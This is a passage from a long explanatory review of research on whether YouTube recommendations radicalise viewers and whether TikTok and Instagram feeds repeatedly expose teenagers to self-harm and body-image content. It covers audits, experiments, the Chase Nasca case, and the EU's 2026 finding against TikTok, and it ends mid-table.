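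To examine the recommendations themselves, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million of them between May and July 2019, then simulated a viewer who clicks at random five times. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following YouTube's lists of related channels, the viewer reached an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. Following recommended videos, which is what Tufekci described, the viewer did so about once in 2,000. Even that rate is probably too high, because the simulated viewer could not leave the channels in the study, and more than three-quarters of the recommended videos came from other channels. The researchers collected the recommendations without logging in, so personalised ones might have been quite different. They said they could not make bold claims about the recommender's role.

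Ledwich and Zaitsev also used recommendations that YouTube had not personalised, but drew the opposite conclusion. They studied some 800 political channels and found that the recommendations among them favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024).

### What people watched and how they got there

Browsing records show what people watched, even if they never commented. In 2021, the computational social scientist Homa Hosseinmardi and her colleagues published an analysis of the largest set, which covers more than 300,000 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The share of news viewers who watched far-right channels was small and stable, and their viewing on YouTube resembled what they read on other websites. On average, people did not watch more radical material as a session went on. According to *Examining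 the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, a summary by the team's own CSS Lab, some individuals did become radicalised, but there was little evidence that the recommender system was pushing viewers in that direction. The records listed the pages people visited but not the recommendations shown on them.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 American adults. Between July and December 2020, they used a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened, including its recommendations and whether they subscribed to the channel. The researchers used experts' lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.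 The alternative category is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which alone accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

Six per cent of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 15 per cent watched at least one from an alternative channel. About 85 per cent of the views of extremist videos came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. In 2018, many participants had answered questions about their attitudes to women. Other things being equal, the researchers' model predicts that someone with the most hostile answers would watch 51 minutes of extremist videos a week, and someone with the least hostile answers about five seconds.

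The title also lists external links as a cause, but the evidence for this is less striking. People came to 47 per cent of extremist videos from another website, compared with 42 per cent of mainstream media videos.

Chen and colleagues then counted how often anything like a rabbit hole occurred, adding one condition at a time:

| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
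| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It was a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

If we count only the cases that ended at an extremist channel, the last row falls to 0.002 per cent of views and 1 per cent of participants. The test leaves out anyone who had already subscribed to such a channel, even if they subscribed because of a recommendation in 2017. But it favours the theory in one respect, because it counts a single click whether or not the person went on to anything worse.

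Subscribers to extremist channels account for most of this viewing, but YouTube also recommended extremist videos to people who had not subscribed to such channels. These non-subscribers saw 55 per cent of all recommendations for extremist videos and made up about half of the cases in which someone followed one. Subscribers saw the other 45 per cent despite being only about 3 per cent of participants, so on average each saw roughly 26 times as many of these recommendations as a non-subscriber.

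### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Researchers can isolate what the recommender does by removing the viewer's choices. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) did this with 100,000 sock-puppet accounts in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account was assigned one political leaning, from very left to very right, and watched 100 videos of that leaning for 30 seconds each. It then opened one of those videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

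The researchers measured extremity in two ways, with different results. First, they scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) by the politics of the people who had shared it on Twitter. Over the 20 steps, the scores of the congenial videos watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and fell from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts. These changes are too small to matter much, and the accounts with more moderate leanings showed no such trend.

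They then counted recommendations from a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth. About 36 per cent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, including 32 per cent of the centrist accounts. The accounts had not been trained on any of these channels, so this is some evidence of escalation from a moderate start. However, the list included socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white nationalists, so a centrist account that was recommended a "problematic" channel was not necessarily recommended an extremist one.

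Following recommendations blindly shows where they lead, but not whether a real person would have ended up somewhere milder or more extreme by choosing for themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to make that comparison. It works like this:

1. The researchers take 120 consecutive videos from the history of a real person, who was part of an American panel between October 2021 and December 2022.
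2. Four logged-in bots with cleared histories watch the first 60 of these videos in the same order. YouTube now has the same evidence about all four.
3. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the person really watched.
4. The other three stop imitating the person. One always takes the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the first 15 on the home page.
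5. The researchers compare how partisan the four sets of 60 videos are.

They treat the difference as the part of the person's viewing that comes from preference:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Suppose the person's last 60 videos average 0.18 on the study's scale, where 0 is the centre and anything above 0.16 is far right. If the bot that follows the sidebar averages 0.10, the preference is the difference, 0.08, and following the recommendations would have led this person to milder videos. A negative number would mean that the recommended videos were more extreme than the ones the person watched.

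The researchers ran the bots in early 2023 with histories from 125 viewers, repeating most of the runs. They deliberately included 93 far-right histories, because these made up only about 1 per cent of the whole collection. The preference was positive on average for all three rules. It was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels, whom the recommendations steered towards more moderate videos. For the 32 centrist viewers, the group the escalation theory is about, the recommendations stayed close to neutral and differed little from what the viewers chose. The gap did not change noticeably over the 60 videos. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

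The design also helps to explain why, in browsing records from 2016 to 2019, people who watched two, three or four partisan videos in quick succession went on to watch more. After such a burst, the gap between the real person and the bots widened, which suggests that what the person wanted had changed, rather than that the recommender was overreacting to the burst.

In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos and then switched to the history of a moderate one. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 moderate videos, however long the earlier history had been. Home page recommendations also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

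A real person may take a long time to watch thirty videos. The median participant in Chen and colleagues' study spent only 12 minutes a week on YouTube in the browser they monitored, and at that rate thirty videos could take weeks. The experiment also assumes that the viewer stops watching the old channels entirely, whereas a person with doubts may keep watching some of them.

A more basic difficulty is that what the experiment treats as preference may partly result from recommendations. Some of the person's 60 videos were probably recommended by YouTube. If the sidebar offers 19 mild videos and one vicious one, and the person picks the vicious one, this counts entirely as preference in the experiment, although the person might never have found that video alone. The bots show that taking the recommendations as they come leads to milder viewing than these people's actual choices did, but not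 what the same people would have watched on a YouTube that recommended nothing. The scores also measure partisanship by channel, so a channel that became more hateful without becoming more partisan would keep the same score.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, used real people's own accounts instead of copies. In the autumn of 2020, they gave 1,639 American users one of 24 starting videos. Some participants then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most. Others had to follow a rule, such as always taking the second one. The study separates three ideas that people often run together:

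| Idea | What would show it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chamber | Recommendations differ according to the user's party or viewing history | Mild, and the difference between parties appeared only when users chose for themselves |
| Content rabbit hole | Recommendations depend on what the user is watching now or has just watched | Strong, whether users chose or followed a rule |
| Radicalisation pathway | Recommendations become both narrower and more extreme | Narrower, but moving towards moderately conservative videos |

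A content rabbit hole in this sense is a form of repetition. The two most recent videos influenced recommendations most, which fits how quickly the bots' far-right histories stopped affecting the sidebar. The drift towards moderately conservative videos affected users of both parties. *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, a Brookings article on an earlier stage of the project, notes that YouTube may simply have more conservative videos to recommend. For a left-wing user, this drift leads away from the left-wing extreme that the theory predicts. The study covers one session per person with a convenience sample, so it cannot show the effects of watching every night for a year.

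### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Tufekci's claim was about radicalisation, which involves what people believe as well as what they watch. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on beliefs by building a site that looked like YouTube and controlling what it recommended. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Half of the participants got balanced recommendations, with two of the four taking the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half got slanted ones, with three of the four taking the same side. Slanted recommendations lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised it by 6 points for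 liberals.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. The researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments were large enough to detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04. They found two such effects, both in the third experiment and towards the conservative end of the scale. The effect was 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose opening video was conservative. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same subject.

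The fourth experiment comes closest to testing the escalation theory. Its 1,032 participants watched fixed sequences of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones. Moderates' views did shift slightly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos, so the participants were not impossible to persuade.

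In the experiments where people chose their videos, sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. That is long for a laboratory study but short compared with the seven weeks after which Gauthier and colleagues found a change of opinion on X. Liu and colleagues also had to avoid the subjects that worry people most, since it would be unethical to deliberately show participants increasingly extreme white nationalist videos. An argument about the minimum wage may be a poor substitute for propaganda that offers lonely people an enemy and a community. The experiments are good evidence that slanted recommendations don't quickly change the minds of ordinary viewers. As the researchers acknowledge, they provide little evidence about whether a few susceptible people change slowly.

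While preparing the experiments, the team also analysed the transcripts of videos that YouTube itself recommended. The videos did not become more extreme along a chain of recommendations, and very extreme videos tended to lead to slightly milder ones. Like the 2019 data, these recommendations were not personalised.

### Viewers' demand and the changes of 2019

Most of this evidence fits a demand explanation, in which people with extreme views look for extreme videos and YouTube supplies them. Viewers subscribed to the channels, many had held hostile attitudes for years, and they chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have given them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, did little to reduce overall consumption of conspiracy material because users found it elsewhere. If demand is the main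 cause, changing YouTube's recommendations would do less good than critics hope.

However, YouTube had already changed its recommendations. After heavy criticism, it announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content and harmful misinformation. According to Chen and colleagues, the company said in June that watch time from recommendations of such material had fallen by 50 per cent, and in December that it had fallen by 70 per cent for recommendations from channels people did not subscribe to. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures against viewing data. If they are roughly right, recommendations must have been responsible for a good deal of this viewing before 2019, since the company could hardly have cut it so much otherwise. But the percentages do not show whether those recommendations had led people step by step toward extremism.

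The dates of the data matter a great deal here:

| Study | Period | Real people's viewing | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Callaghan and colleagues | by 2013 | no | yes |
| CSS Lab's browsing histories | 2016 to 2019 | yes | no |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | comments up to 2018, recommendations from mid-2019 | comments only | yes, not personalised |
| Chen and colleagues | late 2020 | yes | yes |
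| Brown and colleagues | autumn 2020 | one guided session | yes |
| Haroon and colleagues | by July 2022 | no | yes |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | histories from 2021 and 2022, bots in 2023 | replayed by bots | yes |

None of these studies recorded both what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them before the changes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the earlier system is impossible to recreate, so outsiders may never be able to test Tufekci's claim about YouTube in 2018. The browsing histories count against the strongest version of that claim, because mass radicalisation should have increased the far-right audience's share of news viewers, and that share did not grow.

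The changes also make the later evidence for demand harder to interpret. The people who subscribed to extremist channels in 2020 may have discovered them through recommendations in 2016. Chen and colleagues point out that even the 2018 survey of attitudes came too late to rule this out, because YouTube could already have contributed to the hostility the survey measured.

Recommendations still offer more of this material to people already inclined towards it. In Chen and colleagues' study, 41 per cent of the recommendations participants saw beside extremist videos were for other extremist videos, and about 13 per cent were for alternative ones. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream and other ordinary videos.

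This helps to explain why some reviewers blame the recommender more than these studies do. In Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022), six of the seven studies on extremist content implicated YouTube's recommendations in creating pathways to it. Five of the six linked the recommendations to filter bubbles, which are closer to repetition than to escalation. The sixth found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks. Matching videos by subject can produce this result without favouring extremism, because both videos are on the same subject. Even so, a young person sent to the first video by a worried teacher might find the second.

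The evidence as a whole makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations since 2019 have led typical viewers towards extremism step by step. It does not establish whether they did so before then, or rule out that YouTube helps committed viewers find more extremist content.

### How a low average can hide concentrated harm

Averages can show what happens to most viewers, but a few people can have a very different experience without changing the average much. Suppose recommendations make 990 viewers more moderate by 1 point each on some scale, and 10 viewers more extreme by 50 points each. The average change is (−990 + 500) / 1,000, or about −0.5. A study that reported only this average would correctly show a moderating effect overall, but would not reveal that 10 viewers had become much more extreme.

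In Chen and colleagues' study of real viewing, 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. These heavy viewers typically spent 16 hours a week on YouTube. Among everyone who watched any extremist video, the mean time spent on such videos was 8 minutes a week, but the median was only 0.6 minutes. Popular Science's headline, *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, is a fair summary of the study.

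Exposure was also uneven among the sock puppets, although they all followed the same procedure. The 100,000 accounts received about 90,000 recommendations for problematic channels, an average of 0.9 each. If these had been distributed at random, about 59 per cent of the accounts would have received at least one. Only 36 per cent did, and those accounts received two or three on average. Once a trail of recommendations reached one such channel, it was apparently more likely to reach another, as we would expect from a system that matches each recommendation to the current video.

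Brown and colleagues inspected each person's path in their earlier analysis of 527 users, who had all followed fixed rules for what to click. They found 14 users, just under 3 per cent, whose final recommendations were both narrow and more extreme than 95 per cent of all those in the study. These users could not choose what to click, so their choices during the session cannot explain the result, although their earlier viewing might.

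In Chen and colleagues' study, 1 per cent of participants followed a recommendation from less extreme material to an extremist channel without subscribing to any such channel. If the same were true of all 250 million or so American adults, it would be about 2.5 million people in under six months. This estimate is very rough, because 1 per cent of the sample is only about a dozen participants. Most of the 2.5 million might also have left after a few seconds. Outsiders know little about the heaviest viewers, because they made up only 0.6 per cent of the sample, or about seven people. YouTube has records of all its heaviest viewers, and could report how their recommendations changed in the months before they first subscribed to an extremist channel.

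### Phones and short-video feeds

The browsing studies of YouTube recorded people at computers. Chen et al. and Hosseinmardi et al. both warn that viewing on phones could differ. On YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels, viewers do not pick each video from a list.

A demand-side explanation relies on people seeking out what they want by subscribing, searching or following links. They do less of this in a feed that starts by itself, so the recommender is more responsible for what they see. However, a viewer can get through 30 short videos in a few minutes, so a feed that discounted past viewing as quickly as YouTube's sidebar would soon stop showing material the viewer had lost interest in. The YouTube studies cannot show whether these feeds do discount it that quickly, and YouTube's 2019 changes are no guide to other companies' systems.

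The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's "alpha male" account on TikTok ended up with videos that supported Hitler, which looks like escalation. But the analysts had no matching account on which videos were chosen independently of the feed, so we can't tell how much of this came from the feed and how much from the way they used the account.

Researchers could adapt the counterfactual design to a short-video feed. They would need volunteers' complete viewing records, including the time spent on each video. Several accounts would replay the first part of a record. One would then keep copying the person's swipes, while the others would watch every video for the same length of time. Raters would score how extreme each video was without knowing which account it came from. Copying the swipes would be difficult because the feed would soon show the accounts videos the real person never saw, and the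 researchers would have to predict how long that person would have watched them.

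## Repeated exposure to content about sadness, self-harm and body image

When a feed keeps returning to one theme, such as loneliness, the concern is how many videos on that theme a user sees, so the evidence against step-by-step escalation on YouTube has little bearing here. Repetition is also easier to measure than escalation, because researchers can sort videos by theme and count them without deciding which are more extreme.

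A count of repeated exposure depends on the period measured and how broadly the theme is defined. Two teenagers might each watch 200 videos about self-hatred in a month, one seeing about seven a day among hundreds of others and the other seeing them all over two nights. Most people would worry more about the second teenager, although the monthly count is the same. A broad theme such as "mental health" includes both a psychologist's advice about sleep and a video that romanticises despair, so many of the videos counted may be harmless.

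### Amnesty International's tests of TikTok

For *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International worked with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American research group, to program more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. The accounts watched and rewatched videos about mental health. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts with this interest were related to mental health and potentially harmful, about ten times the volume shown to accounts that had expressed no such interest.

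Amnesty International reported that in the fastest tests, more than half of a new account's feed was about mental-health struggles within 20 minutes of the account signalling interest in the topic. Several videos recommended in a single hour romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

The comparison with uninterested accounts is the most informative part of the study because it shows that the accounts' viewing changed their feeds, rather than TikTok showing sad videos to every 13-year-old. But rewatching is a strong signal of interest. A teenager who watches one sad video and swipes past the next two sends a more mixed signal, so her feed would probably change more slowly.

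Amnesty repeated the exercise in France in 2025 with three test accounts, again posing as 13-year-olds. According to Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint*, their feeds shifted mostly to mental-health content within 15 to 20 minutes, and videos expressing suicidal thoughts appeared on two of them after about 45 minutes. Amnesty International (2025) reported that videos romanticising suicide appeared on the accounts within three to four hours. Twelve automated accounts also received more mental-health content after signalling interest in it.

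Amnesty's results are better evidence of repetition, with a few dangerous videos among many on the same theme, than of escalation. Videos about sadness appeared first, then videos about suicidal thoughts, then videos romanticising suicide, but rarer videos take longer to appear even in a feed that never changes. If one video in 300 in a depressive feed romanticised suicide, and an account watched two videos a minute, the first such video would appear after two and a half hours on average, even if the feed had not become more extreme. To show escalation, Amnesty would need to find that such videos made up a growing share of the feed.

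Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok has repeatedly disputed Amnesty's findings and pointed to its rules and user tools. Dittmer, the Amnesty researcher who worked on the tests, considers these tools part of the problem because they leave the default feed unchanged.

### Accounts with a history of self-harm content

The Molly Rose Foundation is a British suicide-prevention charity set up by the father of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at the age of 14. For Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025), researchers used TikTok and Instagram accounts registered to a 15-year-old girl. The accounts had already engaged with material about suicide, self-harm and depression. The researchers then judged what the platforms recommended:

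| Feed | Videos reviewed | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's For You feed | 242 | 96% |
| Instagram Reels | 300 | 97% |

Only about ten of the TikTok videos and nine of the Reels were not potentially harmful, based on the sample sizes given in CARE's *Tik Tok and Instagram accused of targeting children with self-harm and suicide* (2025).

These percentages are far higher than those in the audits of new children's accounts, but they describe the feed of a girl who has already shown an interest in this material. They don't show what an average fifteen-year-old sees. The Molly Rose Foundation also counted videos as potentially harmful "particularly if viewed cumulatively or in large amounts", so many of them might be harmless in another feed. However, TikTok's feed also regularly recommended videos that promoted and glorified suicide, according to Euronews (2025).

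Meta said it disagreed with the report and called its method limited, and TikTok said the findings did not reflect people's real experience of the app. This is a fair objection to reading 96 per cent as the share of harmful videos in teenagers' feeds, but it does not refute the narrower finding that two large platforms showed an account with this history almost nothing but harmful videos. The danger depends partly on how long that history is, because a feed that narrows this far after ten videos is more dangerous than one that does so after a thousand.

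A second study by the foundation used data from nearly 2,000 real young people. *Half of girls exposed to harmful content online* (The Independent, 2025) reports that half of the girls encountered harmful content, such as posts about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, in a single week. Teenagers were twice as likely to see "high risk" posts on TikTok and X as on other major platforms. The study gives a better idea of how common exposure is, but not of how often it is repeated, because the headline figure does not separate girls who saw one such post from those who saw hundreds.

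YouTube has faced similar criticism. In *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, simulated a 13-year-old American girl who had just watched a video about eating disorders. Of the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended next, nearly two-thirds were about eating disorders or weight loss, and the group judged about a third of the 1,000 to be harmful videos about eating disorders. A system that matches recommendations to the current video would produce much of this result for any subject. The recommendations are still a risk to a girl who is curious about eating disorders, because after a single video most of what she is shown concerns eating disorders or weight loss.

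### What Meta found in teenagers' own feeds

All these tests used invented teenagers, except for the foundation's second study. Meta has examined what real ones saw. In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal study for which the company had asked 1,149 teenagers, during the 2023–24 school year, how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Meta's researchers then took a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months and classified them by hand. They compared the 223 who often felt bad with the rest:

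| Share of posts seen | Often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that judged or displayed bodies, or touched on disordered eating | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Posts with mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

At the rates in the first row, someone who sees 200 posts a day would see 21 such posts instead of about seven. Instagram's rules allowed this sort of material.

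Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made some teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad looked for such posts or lingered on them. Both may happen to the same person, with each making the other worse. But unlike the sock puppet tests, the study supports the claim that this material was concentrated among the real teenagers most likely to be vulnerable to it.

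The researchers also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5 per cent of the sensitive posts. This is not surprising, because engineers built the tools to catch posts that broke the rules, but a platform has to recognise sensitive posts before it can limit repeated exposure to them. A Meta spokesman said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer products for them.

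### How a platform can break up a cluster

TikTok calls its main remedy dispersion. Isola explains that the company's dispersion models are designed to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are within the rules but may be a problem when someone watches them repeatedly. Such a system needs a classifier that assigns videos to themes, a count of how many videos on a theme the user has seen recently, and a rule for holding back the next one when the count gets too high. This amounts to the cap in the toy feedback loop.

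Real caps are easier to get round. If a platform limited each theme to 15 per cent of a feed and treated sadness, loneliness, heartbreak and self-hatred as four separate themes, they could still make up 60 per cent of the videos without breaking any limit. A cap applied separately to each batch, like X's variety rules, would also not limit the total over a long night.

TikTok still does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. In its 2025 risk assessment, the company writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It also rates a broad group of risks, including repeated exposure, as medium-high in severity and "likely" in probability, and judges that its safeguards reduce the overall risk to medium.

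Isola points out a flaw in TikTok's evidence for that last step. The company cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that break no rules. TikTok could remove every prohibited video within a minute and still show someone a hundred permitted ones about despair. To find out whether dispersion works, TikTok would have to compare the feeds of people with and without it.

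### The users TikTok left out

In 2021, TikTok changed its system to stop harmful themes from flooding users' feeds, but kept 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group. The test ran for up to a year and was meant to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of how reliably people return to an app. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises what Bloomberg learned about the test in August 2026 from a confidential TikTok document.

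The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok wrote a 14-page review of his account in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety. The review, which remains under court seal, stated that TikTok's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

They also examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks. Seventy-three per cent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules. Almost 10 per cent broke rules against normalising suicide or self-harm, according to Reddick (2026) in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

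Those figures work out at about 540 videos a day, six times the median that Xue and colleagues cite. Nearly 400 of them had sad themes and around 50 broke the rules. Even if dispersion had strictly limited sad themes to a fifth of his feed, he would still have seen about 1,500 such videos in two weeks if he had watched as much, compared with the 5,500 or so he did see.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues "to invest significantly in Trust & Safety", including in detection systems and in teams that remove content that breaks its rules. But removing prohibited videos would have taken out only about a tenth of what Nasca saw, and none of the 73 per cent.

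In August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok to release the full review and explain why it had included minors in control groups. A separate lawsuit in New York alleges that TikTok ran "placebo" experiments on users who tried to turn on a safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026).

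### What one case can show

Unlike sock-puppet tests, Nasca's records can show that a real teenager's feed became as concentrated as those in Amnesty's tests and stayed that way for two weeks. They also show that hundreds of prohibited videos got past TikTok's moderators. TikTok was able to sort his videos by theme after his death, so the themes were recognisable, although sorting videos for one account is much easier than doing so for millions of accounts as people scroll.

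His records can't show that the feed caused his death, because nobody knows what he would have seen or done with dispersion switched on. He may have lingered on sad videos because he was already in distress, the feed may have deepened that distress, or both. TikTok reviewed his account because he had died, so the review leaves out any users who had equally bleak feeds and recovered.

Even his place in the control group is weaker evidence than it seems. About 10 per cent of the American users who died would have been in that group by chance if dispersion made no difference to anyone's risk, and about 18 per cent if it halved the risk. A single death in the control group does little to distinguish between these possibilities. His place there does show that TikTok had a measure it thought might protect people like him and chose not to apply it to his account.

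TikTok could not have learned whether dispersion worked without withholding it from some users, which is a partial defence of the test. Outside researchers have spent years asking platforms for experiments of this kind. But researchers running a medical trial of a protective treatment would normally seek consent, take special care with minors and stop early if the untreated group was clearly doing worse. Bloomberg describes TikTok's test as a way to measure engagement, which is a poor reason to leave a 16-year-old without a safeguard for months.

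### What the control group could reveal

The data from this test may be the best existing evidence about repetition. If TikTok chose the control group at random, the 15 million people in it should have resembled the other roughly 135 million in every respect except dispersion. Researchers could compare how many people in each group had a week in which sad themes filled more than half of their feed, and how long such periods lasted. They could also check whether dispersion reduced sad themes overall or only replaced one with another, such as heartbreak with loneliness.

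The effect of dispersion on time spent would matter too. If dispersion greatly reduced clusters but barely reduced time spent, TikTok would have had no commercial reason to go on withholding it. A large drop in time spent would suggest that part of the company's audience used the app for the clusters.

Deaths would be much harder to study, even with groups of this size. If 10 in every 100,000 users died by suicide in a year, the control group would have about 1,500 deaths and the other group about 13,500, enough to detect a difference in rates of roughly 5 per cent. But dispersion can only help people whose feeds would otherwise fill up with distressing content. If they accounted for a tenth of all deaths and dispersion prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by 2 per cent, too little to detect. TikTok also doesn't usually know when a user has died, so someone would have to link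 accounts to death records. Mood surveys or searches for help would give an answer sooner if the company recorded them for both groups.

### The European Commission's finding of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system. The Commission uses this term to mean that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the For You feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

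Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said they had deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as food diaries and videos that glamorise thinness. One official called this the "least harmful" category. This choice makes the case harder to win because no single video looks bad, but it also prevents TikTok from answering that its moderators have since removed the offending material.

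The Commission spent two and a half years on its methods of investigation. It obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. It concluded that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself but had not analysed them properly, and that the tools meant to interrupt a cluster do not work:

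| TikTok's tool | The Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|
| Dispersion, which mixes in other subjects | Does not reduce similar recommendations enough |
| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly |
| Tapping "not interested" | Stops working after a while |

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that the Commission attributes the last of these to the system giving viewing time priority over a user's stated wish to see less of something. That is plausible for a system that adds up predicted actions. A girl who taps "not interested" on one dieting video and then watches the next five to the end has given the system one explicit signal to show fewer and five implicit signals to show more. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. Officials said the investigation had inspired part of the EU's proposed KIDS Act.

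TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresented how the platform is built and how seriously it takes safety. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The Commission is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram have the same effect.

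Outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the tools. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't design around them, which is sensible for a regulator but means that nobody else can repeat the tests. The investigators' sample of twenty thousand videos is also less than three times what Nasca saw in a fortnight. It could cover a handful of accounts in depth or hundreds briefly, and a brief sample might miss repetition, which takes time to develop.

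The finding also complicates the criticism of TikTok's control group, because if dispersion barely works, the 15 million people who went without it lost little. Their loss could still have been large if dispersion was fairly effective in 2021 and TikTok has weakened it since, or if it helps most users but fails those with the strongest interest in a theme. The results of the 2021 test would help to settle how much they lost, and TikTok would have good reason to publish them if they showed that dispersion worked.

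### Whether such videos also help people

Someone who feels desperate at night may be relieved to hear a stranger describe the same feeling. Videos about depression and eating disorders can give people words for what is happening to them, reduce shame and point them to treatment. A platform that suppressed the whole subject would also hide accounts of recovery, and might leave its unhappiest users feeling that people like them should not be talked about.

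Some evidence of repeated exposure comes from *"I See Me Here"* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of people who watched mental-health videos on TikTok. Participants valued the feed because it had brought them recognition and a community, often without their having to look for either. But they also found it hard to steer once it had started to show them distressing videos. The same property produced both experiences, because a feed that brings lonely people a community they didn't look for will also keep showing them videos about loneliness.

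Research on newspapers suggests that the kind of story matters as well as the subject. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared Austrian press reports from 2005 with the suicide rates that followed. Reports about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them were associated with lower rates, while repeated reports of the same suicide were associated with higher rates. These are correlations from print journalism, and a newspaper reader sees a few such stories a month, not hundreds a day. They still suggest that a count of videos "about suicide" or "about mental health" mixes material with opposite effects, which is a weakness of Amnesty's broader figures.

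The objection is strong against removing such videos, but weaker against limiting how often they appear. If a fifth of someone's feed is about depression, they still have plenty of chances to feel less alone, and they can search for more videos or follow the people who make them. Someone who has already watched fifty of these videos in a day probably gets little further comfort from watching hundreds more.

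A limit could still do harm if its classifier were crude. Software that detects sadness but can't distinguish stories of recovery from stories of despair would cut both by the same proportion. It might even cut recovery stories more, if some creators disguise despairing videos to avoid the limit while therapists continue to label theirs plainly.

Asking users what they want does not fully solve the problem either. Shortly before Britain's new online safety rules took effect in 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation found that TikTok and Instagram let teenagers give negative feedback on recommendations, as the regulator required, but also let them ask for more of the same, including posts about suicide and intense depression. Both teenagers who have found a supportive group and teenagers who are getting worse might use that option.

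## Whether exposure causes harm

The sixth premise is that harmful material hurts some of the people who see it. Meta's internal study of teenagers on Instagram linked seeing body-focused posts with feeling bad about one's body, but could not show whether the posts harmed the teenagers, unhappy teenagers sought out the posts, or each led to the other. Something else, such as bullying at school, could also have caused both the unhappiness and the viewing.

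### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed one thing and left the rest alone:

| Explanation | Researchers change what people see | Researchers change people's mood |
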